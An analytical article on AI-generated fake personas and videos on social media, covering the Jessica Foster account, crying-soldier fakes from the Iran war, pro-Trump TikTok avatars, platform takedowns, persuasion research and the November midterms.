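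In one video, a woman in the snow tells her parents that she is freezing and soaked but standing her ground "to help make America great again". She then asks whether she has earned a follow and a thumbs up. In another, posted on 12 April, a woman tells her father that it is almost Christmas and asks viewers to tap the red plus sign on her profile. Foster's first caption similarly asked for hearts. A third video, of a man crying near a flag-draped coffin, had more than 764,000 views on TikTok.

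Some of the faults also appeared on Foster's uniforms. The woman in the Christmas video had a gibberish name tape and three periods in "U.S.". Gregory Daddis, a historian who served in the Army for 26 years, noticed rank insignia in the wrong place and women with muddy faces but "nearly perfectly waxed eyebrows". Some videos had the visible watermark of Veo, Google's video generator. Tuquero added that Veo clips typically last eight seconds or less, so a very short video is another reason for suspicion, although many real clips are short too.

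### Two totals for the same accounts

Both published versions of the article say the 11 accounts had more than 174,000 followers. One version lists 24.9 million views, and the other, apparently later, lists 29.6 million. Tuquero does not explain the change in either version.

New views are unlikely to explain the 19 percent rise in the total, and it is more likely that PolitiFact corrected its addition or included videos it had missed. The highest average for any account rose only about 0.2 percent, from 465,127 to 466,192 views per video, and the lowest stayed at 628. The accounts she had asked the platforms about were also unavailable by 15 April, the day before the article's publication date, so they could not have kept gaining views.

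By either total, the accounts had more than 140 views for every follower, so most of the views probably came from people who did not follow them and saw the videos through recommendations or shares. Foster's audience is hard to compare with theirs because her follower count is known but her number of views is not. An operator with 11 small accounts may reach as many people as one with a famous account.

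### Labels that commenters missed

Some of the videos had AI labels, but Tuquero found that people commenting on them still did not seem to realize they were fake. She did not publish a count of the comments, and viewers who noticed the label may have scrolled past without commenting. Still, her finding shows that not every viewer takes in a label. The experiments on labels and warnings tested people who had been shown the notice, whereas someone watching a crying soldier on a phone may overlook it.

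The platforms acted after PolitiFact contacted them, as Instagram apparently did with Foster after the Washington Post's enquiry. TikTok removed the accounts under a rule against misleading AI content about matters of public importance, such as an active conflict. Facebook removed the pages for breaking its policies but did not tell PolitiFact which policies. It said the pages had not been earning money through its payment programs. YouTube removed a channel for spam.

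The fakes also reached people with relatives in the war. Thirteen US service members had died by 15 April. Shannon Razsadin, who runs the Military Family Advisory Network, told PolitiFact that the videos made families who were already coping with uncertainty more anxious. In Task & Purpose's *Military families face waves of AI videos meant to sow discord*, Ellen Gustafson of We the Veterans & Military Families described people reusing pictures of real soldiers who had died and setting up fake fundraisers.

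### How PolitiFact checked one clip

On 4 April, an X account posted a video of a woman in US uniform crying, with smoke and a stalled vehicle behind her. Other accounts shared it on X, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, and one X post drew 4.4 million views.

Tuquero (2026), in *Does this video show a US soldier crying*, compared details at different moments in the video. The stars on the woman's flag patches changed in shape, number and direction, and marks on her neck that looked like moles disappeared and reappeared. Poor video quality can blur a mole, but it does not normally rearrange the stars on a patch. A video generator has to draw the same small details repeatedly and can fail to keep them consistent, even when each frame looks convincing. Someone checking a still picture of Foster could not use this test.

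The caption on X also changed the meaning of the clip. In it, the soldier said she did not want the war and wanted peace. In the speech Tuquero quotes from the video, the woman says she misses her home and family but adds, "I'm still here, serving my country." With that line as the caption, the same video could have presented her as an example of patriotism.

Outside facts can be more useful for checking a video that depicts a specific event. PolitiFact (2026) also examined a video of a toddler crying over a service member's coffin. By then the military had returned the remains of seven of the dead, and news reports indicated that none of the seven had a child that young. The video of the crying woman included no name, unit or location, so there was no similar record to check.

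### X's rule on payments

X pays some of its subscribers based on the engagement their posts attract, which gives them a reason to post dramatic fakes. On 3 March, its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that users who posted AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing that they were AI-generated would lose these payments for 90 days, and permanently after a further violation. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* described this as X's first rule requiring any disclosure of AI content.

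The rule does not remove the videos. 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI Generated War Footage* (2026) quotes Bier as saying that X would find violations through technical signals in the files or through Community Notes, which are user-written corrections. The Times of Israel's *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant* notes that most users earn nothing from X and so have nothing to lose, and that Bier did not mention photographs. A still picture like Foster's would apparently have been exempt.

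A Community Note appears only when raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Silverman and Mantzarlis reported on notes users had written about AI fakes of the war by 2 March, the day before Bier's announcement. Eleven posts with a visible note had over 36 million views. At least 38 other notes had never appeared, and the posts they were about had 47 million views. If X had relied on visible notes alone, the rule would not have applied to posts with more than half of these views. Technical signals might have identified some of those posts, but people can remove such signals from a file.

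These figures show how much the rule might have missed, but there is little evidence of what happened after it took effect. Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, said in mid-March that the feeds he monitored were "still flooded" with AI content about the war, according to AFP's *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026). AFP's fact-checkers were also still finding fakes from premium accounts, including one of a tearful American soldier in a bombed embassy. X did not respond when AFP asked how many accounts had lost payments.

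Bier gave one example of enforcement on 4 March, writing that X had found a man in Pakistan running 31 accounts that posted AI war videos. He said all of them had been hacked and renamed "Iran War Monitor" or something similar on 27 February, the day before the strikes (The Express Tribune's *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos* (2026)). But X could have acted against hacked accounts without the new rule.

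The crying soldier video reached 4.4 million views on X a month after the announcement, so the rule did not stop such videos from spreading. It may still have discouraged some paid users from posting them, but no one has published the count needed to check, which would compare unlabeled AI war videos from paid accounts before and after 3 March. UNB reported that TikTok and Meta did not reply when BBC Verify asked whether they planned similar measures.

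### Where Foster differed

Foster's pictures flattered Trump and the US military. McKenzie Sadeghi of Alethea told ThePrint that the videos of Iranian women made Iran look both powerful and fair to women. The crying Americans are harder to classify, because the woman in the snow uses Trump's slogan and praises her own sacrifice, while the X caption presented another as an opponent of the war.

*How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online*, by Cyabra, another company that sells detection services, describes 47 fake accounts with over 40 million views. Their anti-American themes included American soldiers in distress. Daniel Schiff, who studies technology policy at Purdue University, told PolitiFact that many accounts of this kind have economic motives. Both could be right about different accounts. Iranian state media have used AI fakes, but a video that serves Iran's interests may come from someone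 who only wants views.

Foster's profile also linked to something for sale. Reports on the Iranian women do not mention any product, so their operators would have had to earn money from views or from selling the accounts later. Many of the crying-soldier accounts did not seem to be asking for money either. One soldier wept while promoting a "shop link" that did not exist. A Facebook page called "Brave Marine", with 31,000 followers, led to a site advertising maritime jobs, and the phone number in the site's registration had past links to fraud. Schiff said an operator may first build a following with emotional videos and add sales links later.

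Unlike most of Foster's pictures, the wartime videos also made claims about the war. The Iranian videos suggested that women were part of Iran's fighting forces, some of them as pilots, and the videos of crying soldiers implied that American troops were cold, frightened or unwilling to fight. AAP's *Old videos and AI fakes cloud Middle East conflict* describes other fakes, pictures of handcuffed US troops with the Google Gemini logo still visible, which were shared with a caption about Iran capturing Delta Force soldiers. An Iranian official had claimed in early March that Iran was holding several American soldiers. US Central Command denied it, and by 9 April no capture had been confirmed, according to Annie Lab (2026), which examined an AI video on the same theme.

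Foster's last picture, which showed her aboard a ship in the Strait of Hormuz, came closest to this, but it did not depict a battle, a defeat or a prisoner. Someone who believed she was real might have been deceived into tipping a stranger. A parent with a daughter deployed in the Gulf could mistake the crying women for evidence of what their daughter was going through.

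## Pro-Trump avatars on TikTok and the question of propaganda

Videos of invented Trump supporters also repeated scripts from one account to the next, as the fake soldiers' videos did. In one TikTok video, a blonde woman at a racetrack says, "If you support Trump, you just made a friend." A brunette says the same at a stadium, and a redhead says it at a basketball court. All three are avatars, a common name for synthetic personas that speak on video. In April 2026, The New York Times' *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* reported on at least 304 TikTok accounts that shared this kind of content.

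TikTok examined the accounts and called them spam, but some researchers thought they looked more like an attempt to influence voters. Commentators had similarly disagreed about whether Foster was a scam or propaganda.

### What the Times found

The Times had been tracking AI-generated pro-Trump posts on TikTok since January, according to Tiffany Hsu's article. Researchers at Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL) found another dozen accounts on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, and an analyst at Alethea found nine on YouTube. The article does not explain how the Times searched, so its count of 304 is a minimum.

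Several clusters of accounts shared captions, profile pictures and sound effects. The same characters appeared on different accounts, including a blonde in braids on a farm, a woman in a wheelchair wearing a purple top, and a Black woman in a red MAGA hat and aviator sunglasses. Some of the accounts followed one another.

At least 13 profiles contained the same garbled sentence, which began "Republican&Proud Of you support Trump". The shared mistake suggests a common source more strongly than a shared slogan would, because two people are unlikely to make it independently. But the profiles may have had different operators, since someone copying a successful account could have pasted the mistake too.

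Most of the accounts claimed to be in American states, but their English was often poor. One caption called Trump the writer's favorite "presidont".

The avatars' faces were less consistent than Foster's. On one account that the Times began watching in early February, the avatar changed six times in 37 videos, once from a brown-eyed brunette to a blue-eyed blonde. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who co-directs GRAIL, suggested that some operators might be making small changes to appeal to particular audiences. They might also have been testing which face drew the most views, or might not have cared whether anyone noticed.

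Each post probably cost $1 to $3 to generate, according to Zuhair Lakhani, a co-founder of Doublespeed, the startup that sells AI-run social media accounts. At that price, the 37 videos would have cost $37 to $111. If all 304 accounts had posted 37 videos each, the total would have been roughly $11,000 to $34,000. That is little for a political campaign but a lot for a lone spammer, who would need to earn it back. The real cost may have been lower because the accounts reused so much material.

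Several accounts had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts had more than 500,000 views, though the Times noted that bots may have inflated the engagement. None of the accounts it reviewed disclosed that the people in the videos were AI-generated.

One avatar reached a much larger audience because Trump reposted a video of her on Truth Social. The avatar, a platinum blonde with more than 51,000 TikTok followers, made unfounded claims about Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor. She had a heavy foreign accent in her first two posts, on 15 January, but sounded American by the next day. Viewers who saw only the video Trump reposted could not have noticed the change. There are no reports that Trump shared a picture of Foster.

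Neither the Times nor the researchers it consulted found a similar left-leaning network. Anti-Trump AI accounts did exist, and AFP's *Fervent and fake* (2026) describes one, a Facebook page that showed Trump riding a tricycle down a street full of rubbish and running from a mob with swords. The page ridiculed a real politician rather than posing as ordinary voters, as the TikTok accounts did.

The newspaper had started with pro-Trump posts, which may have made related accounts easier to find than accounts on the left. In August, Meta announced that it had removed a network run from Iran that used fake Americans to post anti-Republican content. The network was much smaller than the TikTok group, but it shows that operators also invent people to appeal to Trump's opponents.

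### Spammers, sellers or a false majority

TikTok told the Times that a careful review of the 304 accounts had found "zero indication of covert influence operations". It concluded that the operators were spammers trying to attract engagement and said it was removing the accounts. As with the videos of Iranian women, the company had data that outsiders lacked but published none of it, and it had a reason to play down manipulation.

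TikTok's explanation also leaves open how the spammers expected to make money, since the Times did not describe anything for sale on the accounts. They might have planned to build up the accounts and sell them, or to use them for fraud. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of more than 500,000 accounts and pages that used AI-generated posts to find targets for gift-card scams. One avatar in AFP's article asks people who voted for Trump to "say it loud in the comments". Anyone who answers shows a scammer their politics and their willingness to respond to a stranger. There is no evidence that the TikTok operators used the comments this way.

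Daniel Schiff, GRAIL's other co-director, told AFP that many AI influencers are "using politics as a means rather than an end". One pro-Trump avatar's Instagram profile, for example, linked to a site selling MAGA-themed artwork for up to $500. Schiff's description fits Foster and Emily Hart, whose maker wanted money, but it is harder to apply to accounts with nothing to sell.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches people about AI's capabilities, thought the TikTok operators were trying to spread political messages and "give an illusion of a consensus". He pointed to the large number of videos. A person who keeps seeing different women praise Trump may conclude that most people agree with them, even if no single video is persuasive.

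But the number of videos is weak evidence of that intention, because a spammer who cannot predict which video will become popular also has good reason to post hundreds. What the operators did when politics stopped attracting viewers would be more revealing. Someone interested only in engagement would probably switch to another subject, while someone trying to help Trump would have a reason to continue.

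The accounts were also much cruder than the threat some researchers worry about. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of groups of AI agents that work together and adapt their behavior to imitate human social life. Such a group would presumably not reuse the same misspelled profile for a dozen people, as these accounts did. Even so, a TikTok user who saw only one of the women could not have noticed the repetition.

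TikTok and Yoon could both be partly right if someone hired the operators, who may care only about being paid while their client cares about the election. Meta removed 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts belonging to an Israeli operation that Meta believes worked for several clients. Its operators criticized candidates before France's municipal elections and posted partisan material in Togo and Gabon.

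This kind of work is in demand in the United States too. Lakhani said that Doublespeed had turned down requests from Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties, but that many other companies were accepting such contracts. The Republican National Committee said it had nothing to do with the TikTok accounts.

People can also make money from political attacks without working for a political client. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) reported on "ghost creators" whose nearly identical videos attacking Democrats reached millions of viewers. The performers were real people, but AI helped write what they said.

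### Tenbarge and the image of the military

People usually call something propaganda because they believe its maker wants to advance a cause, so an account run only for tips would not qualify. But a picture of a glamorous soldier beside Trump looks the same whether its maker admires him or wants tips, and it could affect viewers the same way. The operator's motive, the content of the pictures and their effect on viewers therefore need separate evidence.

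The journalist Kat Tenbarge said on the left-leaning YouTube channel Courier that the Foster account was pushing "sort of propaganda" for Trump and the US military while objectifying women in the military. In the remarks, which Diaz quoted, she said she thought the account "softens and glamorizes and sexualizes" the armed forces.

The posts support most of this description. They mostly show Foster in pillow fights, with fighter jets and meeting presidents, with no sign of injury, boredom or fear. Her operator also paired the uniform with bawdy captions and used it to advertise pictures of her feet. A picture can make military life look attractive to one viewer while insulting a woman who serves, so the posts could still work as advertising for the Army even if they make a soldier look ridiculous. Some of the veterans who examined the pictures were clearly unimpressed.

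Tenbarge's argument is weaker if "propaganda" means that the operator wanted to help Trump or the Army. The operator might have chosen Trump and the Army because they attracted men who would pay. Ara Rubyan, the conservative commentator, called Foster "just a clever way to sell foot content". Diaz thought Rubyan and Tenbarge basically agreed. They can both be right, because Rubyan was talking about the account's purpose and Tenbarge about what it portrayed.

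Neither of them measured an effect. A researcher could show Foster's pictures to one group and ordinary photographs of soldiers to another, then ask both groups about women in the Army. Without a study like that, the claim that Foster changed how people see female soldiers is only plausible.

### Donovan and the "bot army"

Boston University researcher Joan Donovan was more concerned with what accounts like Foster's could become. "We don't even know if selling feet pics is Jessica Foster's final form," she said in the report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. She warned of information warfare in which anonymous accounts work as a "bot army" to spread propaganda, disinformation or wartime talking points.

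Some influence operations build an audience before introducing politics. Meta removed one based in France and Spain that ran patriotic ads with no political message, apparently to get around Meta's rules on political ads. Once people had followed the operation's pages, the operators began posting political material that favored Russian interests. About 184,200 accounts followed the pages, and the operators spent around $21,400 on ads. Meta found links to freelancers who were probably working for Russians.

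David Agranovich, Meta's director of global threat disruption, described the same approach when discussing an earlier Iran-linked network. He said in a briefing that The Record covered that such operations "often try to build credibility first". The network's Instagram personas had about 41,000 followers but very little engagement from real users.

These examples support Donovan's point about the method, though their operators seem to have had political aims from the start. An account like Foster's would become a propaganda tool only if its operator developed a political aim or sold it to someone who had one. Old accounts are valuable to others. Meta found about 575,000 mostly inactive accounts in Pakistan that it thinks someone was storing for later use. An active account with a million followers, many of them probably sympathetic to Trump, would be far more useful to a propagandist than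 an empty one. There is no evidence that anyone tried to buy Foster's.

It is also unclear whether her followers would have stayed for the propaganda. Someone who followed her for pictures of her feet might ignore a post about Iran, or unfollow her if she posted too many. A single account would not be much of a propaganda force, although hundreds of accounts using the same method could be.

### What experiments suggest about persuasion

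Research on human influencers gives some reason to think that a mostly nonpolitical audience can be persuaded. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 election. They encouraged some to follow five creators who made mostly political videos and others to follow five who rarely discussed politics. The creators in both groups were broadly progressive. The main results come from the subset of participants who could earn $20 for each of nine quizzes they passed on the videos.

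Between August and December, those participants watched an average of 11 to 15 videos per creator. Following either kind of creator moved their policy views to the left by about 0.1 standard deviations, compared with people who followed creators with no political content. The mostly nonpolitical creators did this with far fewer political videos, so each political video probably had a larger effect. Participants also considered these creators more trustworthy. But the experiment did not find that either group of creators made people more likely to vote or attend protests.

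The result supports Donovan's concern that a friendly personality can introduce politics later. It may not apply directly to Foster, because the creators were real people who explained public issues, while her operator mostly posted pictures with short captions. She also appeared with Trump so often that few followers could have thought of her as nonpolitical.

Experiments have found that talking with a chatbot can affect what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI model that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. A control group talked with a model about something neutral. People counted as having signed only if they went to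 a separate website and entered their name and email address.

The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions shifted most among people who had not already supported the petition, while signing increased most among those who had.

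This matters for pro-Trump avatars because many of their viewers probably support Trump already. An avatar might do little to change their opinion of him but still encourage them to donate, share a post or vote. However, the participants were paid to have a conversation, while most people scrolling through TikTok see a video for a few seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage at all may be the main obstacle to using AI this way.

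A persona with a paid page could partly overcome that obstacle. Hart's maker used an AI tool to write replies to customers, who had chosen to talk to her and sometimes confided in her. A political appeal in one of those conversations would resemble the experiments more closely than a picture in a feed does. Nobody has reported that Hart's maker or Foster's operator tried this.

Telling people that they are talking to AI might not protect them from being persuaded. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a conversation with a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot had no AI label and by 13.1 points when it had one, though almost everyone shown the label remembered it afterwards. The chatbot had less effect when people were told that it was meant to persuade them. For an account like Foster's, a notice that it existed to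 sell subscriptions might therefore do more than a notice that she was AI-generated.

Propaganda can also succeed without persuading anyone. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University about their study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign. They followed 11 invented stories about luxury purchases by Volodymyr Zelensky. Each story contained a word that people had almost never used in connection with him, such as "Cartier", so the researchers could count how often that word appeared beside his name on X before and after the story began to spread. On average, a story accounted for about 8 percent of all posts about him in the week after it appeared.

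Researchers could use a similar method to study the TikTok avatars, by checking whether real users began repeating their captions. This would be harder with Foster, whose pictures rarely made a distinct claim that people could repeat. People did talk about Foster herself, but most of the news coverage was about her being fake.

### The network Meta traced to Iran

In August 2026, Meta said it had removed 31 Instagram accounts and four Facebook accounts run from Iran and aimed at Americans. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Atlanta and San Diego. They ran meme pages and posted about immigration, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and their opposition to Republicans, using AI for some of the content.

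The operators also tagged politicians and journalists and messaged them to propose joint posts. None agreed, a Meta spokesperson said in Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*. Meta described the network's reach as "moderate" and its engagement as "meaningful but limited", and shared information about it with US law enforcement.

Meta said its investigation had found links to "actors in Iran". It did not say they worked for the Iranian government, although Axios called the campaign "Iran-backed". The operators connected only through American and Canadian proxies, intermediate computers that hide a user's location. This shows they wanted to appear to be in North America, but it could not by itself have led Meta to Iran. Meta says it generally identifies such networks through technical indicators, behavior and connections between accounts. It did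 not publish the specific evidence in this case, so outsiders have to trust its conclusion.

The table compares what is publicly known about this network with the TikTok accounts and Foster.

| | Iran-linked network | TikTok avatars | Jessica Foster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 35 | At least 304 | One on Instagram |
| Connections between accounts | Meta found coordination | Shared captions, faces and profile text | None known |
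| Operators' location | Iran, according to Meta | Unknown | Unknown |
| Something for sale | None reported | None reported by the Times | Paid pages |
| Platform's conclusion | Coordinated deception | Spam | An unspecified rule violation |

The public has only Foster's posts, the links and the companies' brief statements. Nobody can identify a country from her operator's mistakes, let alone a government. Investigators might be able to identify a person from Meta's login records or the paid sites' payment records, but they would still need to find out whether that person was working for someone else.

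Foster's large following is not evidence of government backing either. She had more than 12 times as many followers as the Iran-linked network. Another operation, which Meta traced to Russia, was in some ways more elaborate than Foster. It used AI-generated analysts with matching photographs and videos, invented research papers, and a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute, but only about 200 accounts followed its Instagram profiles. These comparisons may leave out successful operations, though, because Meta can report only on the ones it catches.

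Meta also says it acts against these networks for coordinated deception, regardless of their political message. Praise for Trump or the Army alone would therefore not have put Foster in this category. Every such network in the report used generative AI in some form, so AI use does not distinguish a government's account from a scammer's.

### The November midterms

The clearest allegations of foreign interference before the elections on 3 November involved deepfakes of real people. In October, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, both Democrats on congressional intelligence committees, described a classified US report that said Russia was using AI to discredit candidates. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that a Russian bot network called Matryoshka spread videos in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher appeared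 to urge people not to vote for Democrats.

The view counts on these videos were misleading. Bots inflated some to 200,000 within an hour, after which the counts stopped rising, and those videos had hardly any likes or reposts. A propagandist who reports to a superior might want high view counts even if few voters see the video.

On 20 October, Storm-1516 spread a video falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for senator in Texas, of sexual assault. One post had more than 1.3 million views. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated falsehoods from the video, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

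Other foreign accounts pretended to be ordinary Americans, as the TikTok avatars did. ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) reported on one such campaign days before the election.

Talarico won, although Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, counts him among the most deepfaked candidates of the year. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) also concluded that AI ads did not seem to sway the elections as a whole, but the experts it consulted thought the real harm might be deeper divisions and lost trust. The results do not support Diaz's sweeping claim in March that Foster marked the end of campaign news anchored in reality, though they cannot rule out a slower loss of trust.

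The election results cannot show how the pro-Trump avatars affected the vote. Republicans lost heavily, but they might have done slightly better or worse without the avatars. Finding a small effect would require comparing similar voters who had and had not seen the videos. Two weeks after the vote, Bode and Groome wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026) that fundamental questions about the technology's effectiveness remained open. No one has published an estimate of how AI personas affected turnout or votes.

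Fake people kept appearing in political videos after the midterms. On 12 November, *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) described at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts posting divisive videos about the trade war between the United States and Canada. The operators had taken the faces of real influencers, added AI voices and redrawn their lips to match the scripts. Since 7 August, the accounts had posted 3,201 videos with 22.1 million views, or about 6,900 views each. The network was almost certainly run from outside North America, but that does not establish a political motive, since Hart's maker was in India and wanted money.
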